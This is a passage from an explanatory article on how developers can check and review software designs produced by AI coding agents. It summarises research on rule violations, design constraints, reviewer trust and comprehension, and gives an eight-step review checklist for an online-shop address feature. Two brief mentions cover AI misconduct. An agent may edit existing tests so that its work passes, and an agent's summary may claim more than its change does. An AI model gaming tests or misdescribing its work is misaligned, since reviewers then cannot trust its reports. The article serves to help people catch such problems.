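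The study also examined 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule. Five of the 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent broke a rule (0.29%), as did nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). The agents' rate was about 1.8 times as high, but with only 14 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. When commits were compared within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 10.2. The study therefore found no significant difference, but it can't rule out a large one. By its estimate, detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 commits.

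Some of the other commits probably involved agents that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike. Either way, violations were rare, and most of the broken rules were already broken before any of these commits.

### Turning a rule into a check

An agent can ignore a rule in a context file, but an automated check will fail any change that breaks the rule. Ghimire and Damian rewrote each dependency rule so that an ordinary program could test it. A developer can do the same with the rule that only code in `orders/` may import `orders/database`.

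She first breaks the rule into three parts: the files it covers (all of them), the exceptions (`orders/`) and the forbidden target (`orders/database`). The program then reads the import lines in every file that isn't an exception and works out which folder each one refers to. Suppose the agent adds this line to `warehouse/labels.py`:

```
from orders.database import find_order
```

The file is outside `orders/` and imports from the forbidden folder, so the check fails and the program reports the file and line. The agent can treat the error like a failed test and correct the code, for example by requesting the order through the order service's interface.

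Many languages have tools for this, so the developer rarely has to write the check herself. She should run it automatically on every proposed change. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of a project that did this, and its developers fixed the violations the check found before each release. If existing code breaks the rule, she can list those files as temporary exceptions, and the check will still catch new violations.

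The conversion can go wrong. Ghimire and Damian had Claude Opus 5.5 convert the rules, and a researcher reviewed every one. Even so, 15 of the 51 rules that the program first reported as already broken when written were false alarms, because the converted rule didn't match the original sentence or omitted an exception. A developer who has the agent write the check can test it by adding a forbidden import, which should make the check fail, and then an allowed one, which should pass.

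### Checking a whole feature against its design

Import rules prohibit connections, but a design also requires some. The address form has to check with the warehouse before saving, yet a program that never contacts the warehouse wouldn't break any import rule. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write checks for the required connections as well as the prohibited ones.

CodeSpec first divides a feature into smaller requirements. For each one, the model lists the pieces of code involved, in order, and supports each link between them with evidence from the request and the existing code. For the shop, the list might be the form, a function that checks whether the parcel has left, the message to the warehouse, and the function that saves the address.

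The model then writes two kinds of checks. Architecture checks test whether each piece exists, connects to the next one as planned, and receives the data. Behaviour checks run the code and test its results, including in unusual cases such as a parcel that has already left. The agent edits the code until all the checks pass or it runs out of turns.

On tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, CodeSpec passed 71.8% of the tests, compared with 43.8% when the same kind of design was left as ordinary text. But these tasks were only part of a set of 30, and the two versions performed about equally on tasks with shorter instructions. In one task, an agent with a text design built most of the pieces, but some connections between them were missing or wrong, and its code passed 56.7% of the tests.

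The overall advantage was smaller. All the agents in this table used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Agent | Tests passed, 30 tasks | Tests passed, 200 tasks | Cost per task, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSpec | 70.7% | 49.9% | $0.16 |
| RTADev, which plans the architecture in text | 65.3% | 46.1% | $0.15 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple general agent | 62.6% | 43.4% | $0.09 |
| Claude Code | 59.8% | 41.1% | $0.10 |

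The uncertainty is about 5 points either way on the 30 tasks and nearly 3 on the 200. Wang and colleagues also ran a set of 100 tasks. CodeSpec again passed the largest share of tests, but it fully completed only 17 tasks, compared with 24 for Mini-SWE-Agent.

On the 30 tasks, removing the architecture checks lowered CodeSpec's score to 66.6%, and removing the behaviour checks lowered it to 64.0%. Both kinds of checks seem to help, though the differences are within the uncertainty.

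These scores measure whether the finished feature works, not how good its design is. The same model writes both the design and the checks. If it wrongly gives the accounts program ownership of the address, its checks will enforce that mistake. The developer therefore has to approve the design before the agent turns it into checks.

### Checking decisions with a model

Some decisions are too loosely worded for an ordinary program to test, but a language model can read the decision record and the code and judge whether they agree. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tried this on 980 records from 109 open-source projects in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*.

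For each decision, a search tool picked out the five passages of code that seemed most relevant. A small model, Marco-o1, then judged whether the code followed the decision, did not follow it, or gave too little information to tell. Three other small models reviewed its answer and gave their own. The researchers checked 305 of the decisions by hand:

| Model | Verdicts correct | Violations found | Reported violations that were real |
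|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral NeMo | 85% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 85% | 87% |

These are good results for such small models, but they may overstate how well the models did. Su and colleagues judged the models' answers without first reaching their own, so a plausible explanation could have swayed them. They also counted a decision as violated if the code showed no trace of it, and with only five passages to read, a model could easily miss the relevant code.

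The models had most trouble recognising when the code alone couldn't answer the question, and three of the four identified at most 69% of those cases. Of the 92 decisions that at least one model misjudged, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how the software runs on a cloud service. The models received only source code, so they probably lacked the configuration files that would have settled some of these. Another 16 concerned communication between parts of a system, which matters most for the shop's address form.

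A model like this would raise too many false alarms if it checked every commit. In the hand-checked sample, Marco-o1 wrongly reported a violation in about 1.7% of the cases that had none. Ghimire and Damian found a new violation in about 0.2% of commits. If both rates applied to 10,000 commits, there would be about 20 real violations, and the model would find 17 or 18 of them and raise about 170 false alarms. Developers would soon stop reading its reports. Small models therefore seem better suited to an occasional review of the whole project, while ordinary programs check each change. Stronger models may raise fewer false alarms.

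### What automatic checks miss

An import check would miss a warehouse program that reads the orders table directly, as would Arcan, the tool that searched Java projects for architectural smells. The shop can prevent such reads by giving the warehouse program a database account without access to that table. Dependency tools also miss some connections in code. Ghimire and Damian cite a test in which ten tools found, on average, 77% of the dependencies they should have found.

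Code can also follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 11 of the 90 runs in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, the automatic checker found no violation, but the model judge gave the program 5 or less out of 10 for following the rules. In some of these programs, one service received another as an input when the program started, so the first could call the second directly without importing it. The judge also made mistakes, and once gave a perfect score to a program with a forbidden import.

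Many rules never become checks. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule but could test only 176. When they couldn't test one, it was often because the sentence named a part of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. Rules about cost, the law or a contract with the carrier are even harder to turn into checks.

A check also can't reveal a rule that nobody thought to write. If the developer doesn't know that a third program copies addresses for invoices, the agent can pass every check and still leave the old address on the invoice.

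## Reviewing a design that an agent produced

The short-path version of the address form passes its tests but can still send a parcel to an old address. Three research groups have measured how often agents' code passes its tests but has another flaw that a reviewer would object to. One group used language models as judges, another wrote extra tests, and the third asked the software's maintainers.

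### Unwritten design rules

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark built from the unwritten rules of six open-source projects. A language model first searched old code reviews for design constraints, such as which errors a function may catch. People then checked which constraints applied to which bug reports and feature requests, leaving 495 tasks with 1,787 constraints. Three language models voted on whether each agent's change satisfied a constraint, violated it or had nothing to do with it.

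One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites, which had a problem with duplicate database results. A developer tried to fix it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The tests passed and the project accepted the change, but developers later found that it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database and reverted it. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also used `distinct()` when it attempted the task, and it passed every test.

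| Task set | Model | Passed the tests | Satisfied every constraint that applied | Violated at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 43% | 36% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 39% | 37% |
| | Kimi K2 | 70% | 33% | 43% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 50% | 37% |
| | GPT-5 | 30% | 39% | 41% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% |

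On the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but violated constraints almost as often as Gemini did. Yu and colleagues measured the association between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found that it never exceeded 0.12. For Gemini 3 Pro, 45% of the changes that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 36% of those that failed.

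The true association may be somewhat stronger than reported. In 13% to 24% of cases, no constraint applied to the agent's change. The paper describes excluding these cases from the calculation, but its published percentages reproduce the reported values only if these cases are counted as non-compliant, which would make any real association look weaker.

The judges are also fallible, and agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. The study does not show that people follow the constraints more often, because it gives no compliance rate for human developers, and some changes that the projects had accepted also broke the constraints.

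### A second set of tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judges with tests. Its 303 tasks pair requirements from real code reviews with bugs planted in similar code from other Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewers' requirement. In one task, a function that exports data has to reject types it can't handle, and the requirement is that the error message names the type. An agent can fix the bug but fail the second set of tests because its error message is too vague.

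| Model | Fixed the bug | Also met the requirement | Share | Share when the agent wasn't told the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 70% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 64% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 46% | 21% |
| All | 644 | 423 | 66% | 51% |

The agents had the requirement in writing in the runs that produced the 644 and 423, and a third of the working fixes still violated it. Without the written requirement, about half of the working fixes violated it.

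These shares probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could break the requirement. Each model also had just one attempt per task. The requirements are small ones about things like error messages and data formats, and none resembles the question of who owns a delivery address.

### Whether maintainers would accept the change

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes by agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much reviewers differ. After adjusting for that, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the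 agents' changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's standards or were too wordy. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed.

METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines, so they left little room for architectural mistakes.

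A failed test doesn't prove that a design is bad either. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be overly strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

### The code and the checklist

In Blake (2026), in *AI Wrote the Code. Now Who Owns the Architecture?*, the developer Barret Blake uses nearly the same example as the shop: a request to let customers update an order's shipping address. The easiest solution, he writes, goes straight from the code that receives the web request to the database table. The core of the shop's version could be this short:

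```
def change_address(order_id, new_address):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    order.address = new_address
    save(order)
```

The agent has put this in the order service, along with a form and a test that changes an address and reads it back. The developer can review it in eight steps.

| Step | What to look at | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions | The plan, the agent's final message and the code | A choice without a reason or an alternative |
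| 2. Look for missing concepts | The words people in the business use | One piece of data standing for two different things |
| 3. Check boundaries and data ownership | Every part that reads or writes the data, including parts that didn't change | Two writers, or a copy that nothing updates |
| 4. Check validation, errors and security | Bad input, failed messages, and who may do what | A failure that looks like success |
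| 5. Run all earlier tests | Every affected program, and any test the agent edited | A failure, or a weaker test |
| 6. Try the next likely change on paper | The next planned feature | Edits in many places, or stored data to convert |
| 7. Remove what isn't needed | Each new file, class and setting | Nothing in the request or the plans uses it |
| 8. Record the decision | The reasons and the rejected alternatives | The reasons exist only in the agent's conversation |

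Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The evidence for the individual steps is mostly indirect, and stronger for some than for others.

### Step 1: the decisions

Those four lines contain several decisions. An address can change at any time, even after the parcel has left. Anyone with the order number can change it. The new address replaces the old one, so the shop keeps no record of earlier addresses. The warehouse isn't notified of the change.

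For each decision, the developer writes down an alternative. For instance, the order service could reject changes once packing starts, or check with the warehouse first. She may well send the design back at this point, because it doesn't keep the warehouse's copy up to date.

Wu's login example shows how many such choices a short request leaves open. The Django case shows why the alternatives matter. The weak fix passed a review that checked only whether it worked, and the project settled on a better one after reviewers compared three. The agent can draft the list, but the developer should also read the code for choices missing from the list.

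### Step 2: missing concepts

People at the shop talk about orders, parcels and labels, but the code represents only orders. That matters because an address can change until the *parcel* has left. If the shop sends an order in two parcels, one may be on a van while the other is still on a shelf. Adding a check for whether the order has left wouldn't solve this, because only part of it may have left.

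The Kalah study is the reason to look for missing concepts, but it didn't show that they cause harm, so finding one only raises the question of whether the code needs it. If the shop always sends one parcel per order, for example, the code doesn't need a separate concept for parcels.

### Step 3: boundaries, dependencies and data ownership

The developer now searches both programs for every use of a delivery address. She finds the copy that the warehouse makes when packing starts, and can work out what happens:

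- 9:00: packing starts, and the warehouse copies the old address
- 9:05: the customer changes the address and sees the new one on the screen
- 9:10: the warehouse prints a label with the old address

She would probably not find this by reading the agent's change, because review tools show the lines that changed (the diff), and the warehouse's code didn't change. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) similarly argues that, across a whole project, reviewing individual changes can miss a gradual drift away from the intended architecture.

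She also checks the direction of the dependencies. In Blake's example project, code that receives web requests must not use the database directly, so the short path breaks the architecture even if it includes every necessary check. If the shop has the same rule, an import check can enforce it.

The best evidence for this step is Mehtiyev and Assunção's finding that agents fail some small bug fixes because they misjudge which part of the program should change.

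### Step 4: validation, error handling and security

The code doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer making the request, so a customer could change the order number and redirect a stranger's parcel to their own house. The code would also accept an empty address, or one in a country where the carrier doesn't deliver.

After the developer points out these problems and the warehouse's copy, the agent might produce this:

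```
def change_address(customer, order_id, new_address):
    order = find_order(order_id, customer)
    check_address(new_address)
    warehouse.confirm(order, new_address)
    order.address = new_address
    save(order)
```

Now `find_order` fails unless the order belongs to the customer, and `warehouse.confirm` fails if the parcel has left. This is much better, but the last three lines can still go wrong. If the warehouse confirms and then `save` fails, the parcel goes to the new address while the order shows the old one. If the warehouse's reply gets lost, the order service can't determine whether the label has changed. One solution is to mark the change as pending, tell the customer so, and resend the request until the warehouse replies. The warehouse must then treat repeated requests as a single change.

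Agents often get error handling wrong. In CodeThread, altered handling of errors and bad input was the only property of inherited code that predicted later failure. In a Django example from SWE-Shield, a function that locks a file should catch only the error that means another program holds the lock. The agent's version caught every operating-system error, so a different fault would look like a locked file. In SWE-Gate, half of the requirements concerned errors, and GPT-5.5 broke 27% of those even when it had fixed the bug. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from a Columbia University lab, also reports silent failures in applications that agents built.

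### Step 5: the earlier tests

The original four lines pass all the shop's earlier tests because none of those tests changed an address, so this step catches nothing here. It is still worth running, since agents' code in SWE-Maintain often failed earlier tests.

The shop lacks a test that covers both programs. The test would place an order, start packing, change the address and read the label. The short path would fail this test. The developer should state the expected result herself, because an agent that has missed the warehouse's copy could write a test that ignores it. She should also check whether the agent edited any existing tests to make them pass.

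### Step 6: the next change on paper

The shop plans to let customers split an order between two addresses next spring. The developer takes the revised code and lists what would have to change:

1. The orders table has room for one address, so the shop needs a table of deliveries.
2. Someone has to convert the existing orders.
3. The form has to ask which delivery the customer means.
4. The message to the warehouse has to name the delivery.
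5. Every report that reads the order's address has to read the deliveries instead.

That is a lot of work for a feature the shop has already decided on. A deliveries table would also add the concept missing in step 2, so she has two reasons to ask for it now. If split orders were only an idea, she would leave the table out and note the limitation.

SWE-Gate offers some support for trying a change on paper. The three stronger models had their worst or nearly worst results on requirements that a fix also cover cases beyond the reported one, and GPT-5.5 met only 63% of these after fixing the bug. But no experiment has tested whether trying a change on paper leads to better designs, and its value depends on how well the reviewer guesses what will change next.

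### Step 7: what isn't needed

The original four lines contain nothing to remove, but the revised version might, because an agent that has just received a list of objections may add too much. Suppose it has written a general interface for several carriers, a setting that turns off the warehouse check, and a log of every address change.

The developer can remove the carrier interface, since the shop has no plans for a second carrier, and the setting, which would only bring back the original bug. Whether to keep the log depends on whether staff need it to settle complaints about lost parcels and on how long the shop may keep old addresses. After removing anything, the developer runs the tests again.

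Both METR's maintainers and the developer on John D. Cook's blog objected to wordy code, so there is reason to expect something to cut.

### Step 8: the record

The record for this decision can be short:

> The order service owns the delivery address. It saves each change only after the warehouse program confirms it. We rejected saving first and sending the warehouse program a message afterwards, because a parcel could leave with the old address. Customers can't change addresses while the warehouse program is down.

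Writing the rule down helps the next agent as well as the next developer. In SWE-Gate, writing the requirement down raised the share of working fixes that met it from 51% to 66%. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and had them revise their work, the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated a constraint fell from 37% to 31%. But in both experiments most of the models then fixed fewer bugs, so the tests in step 5 are more important when the agent has a written rule to follow.

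The record should name a person who can answer for the decision. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

### How a fluent proposal gets accepted

A review also depends on the reviewer, who may trust a machine's output too much, a tendency called automation bias. An agent's design encourages this because it arrives as a complete plan with headings, trade-offs and working code, whereas a colleague proposing a design informally hesitates, forgets things and invites questions. If one developer brings the agent's plan to a meeting where nobody else has thought about the problem, the discussion can easily narrow to the details of that one plan.

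Programmers have noticed something like this in code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, uses the term "surface plausibility" for code that is harder to review because it is so clean and conventional. This evidence is opinion, and the study also describes people who react to such code with extra suspicion.

The agent's own description of its work can mislead too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an error could spread when an agent links a change to the wrong problem report. If the developer approves the link without checking it, every later summary relies on it. At the shop, the agent might describe its work as "updates the delivery address" when the change updates the address in the order service but not in the warehouse. A reviewer who reads that description first may never check the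 warehouse.

### More code than people can understand

Agents can also produce designs faster than anyone can read them. The software engineer Addy Osmani calls the result comprehension debt, the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands (*Comprehension Debt*, 2026).

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, all working on complex and critical software. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before their engineers fully understand it. They also said that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 81% of the leaders reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

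The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo has an interest in these answers because it sells debugging tools, which companies need more when they have trouble understanding AI-written code. Undo's *Runtime Context to Make Coding Agents Work with Complex Code* promotes one such tool, which gives agents a record of what a program did when it ran.

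The figures are also managers' estimates of what their engineers do and understand. Stokel-Walker links the long debugging hours to code nobody fully understood, but a survey can't establish that link, and there is no figure from before AI to compare the hours with. The 35% is best taken as a sign that many managers see a problem.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly all said they had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

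### Experiments on reviewers

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of respondents said they wanted more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. But experiments suggest that knowing an AI was involved doesn't always change what reviewers actually do.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. They randomly labeled the code as written with or without AI, and by a junior or very senior author. The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or how many comments they wrote. But the engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague.

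The Microsoft experiment measured opinions of the code, so it can't show how many bugs the engineers missed. The label also described a person using AI as a tool, and reviewers may treat an agent's independent work differently. But the effect of seniority shows that signs of authority influence professionals even when the code is the same. It's unknown whether an agent's confident tone influences reviewers the way a job title does.

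Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This is a reason to worry about large designs in particular, although the experiment used single revisions.

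A label helped in another experiment, in which Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that the code they were checking came from a language model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those students searched and verified more but had a higher mental workload. The students had to repair short pieces of code, which may explain why they took more notice of the label than engineers who only had to rate code.

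*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested understanding directly. Each of the 35 participants (students, academics and professional developers) wrote one small program alone, wrote another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

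| Origin of the program | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% |
| Written with the AI chat | 80% |
| Written by someone else | 66.9% |

People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood their programs significantly less well. The programs were only one function long, and the model, Qwen3-32B, was fairly small. A developer reviewing an agent's design is probably closer to the last row, because she may have written only the request. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent could answer fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

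None of these experiments asked people to review a system's architecture. They suggest only that people understand less of what they didn't write and catch fewer mistakes when the code is complicated.

### What might help the reviewer

One remedy is for the developer to sketch her own design before she opens the agent's. For the address form, ten minutes and half a page would be enough to cover which program owns the address, what messages the programs exchange, and what happens if one of them is down. She then compares the two designs, and if her sketch has an arrow to the warehouse and the agent's doesn't, she has found the main flaw without reading any code.

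None of these experiments tested such a sketch, but Oertel and colleagues found that people who did more of the work themselves understood the program better, which makes it plausible that a sketch would help. A sketch can also bias her towards her own idea, so she should try to explain any difference from the agent's version, which may be better.

The evidence for having another AI review the design is less encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The generated reviews had drawn their attention elsewhere, so developers may do better to finish their own review before reading the AI's. Stronger models might do better than the one in that study.

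Singh and colleagues' result supports asking for smaller changes. The agent can submit the deliveries table, the warehouse message and the form as three separate changes. She still has to approve the overall design first, because each change could look fine on its own.

### Whether the review cancels the time saved

The strongest practical objection is that a full review takes as long as doing the work. Suppose the developer would need eight hours to build the address form herself. With an agent, she spends one hour on the request and three on review and corrections, so she saves four. If she traces every line through both programs, the review could take seven hours, and she would save nothing.

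Some figures support the objection. In the Undo survey, 79% of leaders said their releases were no faster than before AI. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that in CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build and test runs, activity rose by 59%, while the median team's output to its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Slow reviews could explain that gap, but so could failing builds, which were at a five-year high. By contrast, 349 technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. However, METR had earlier found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down in early 2025.

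The developer can avoid much of this work by reviewing some decisions less closely than others. Most decisions in an internal script don't merit these eight steps. For those that do, doing the steps in order saves time, because the first three need little close reading and can end the review. The short-path address form fails at step 1, after perhaps ten minutes, so she sends it back to the agent without checking its error handling.

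If properly reviewing an important design would take her at least as long as producing one, she should make the main decisions herself and let the agent write the code. Accepting the agent's design without reading it would save the most time this week, but someone will need to understand it when the first parcel goes missing.
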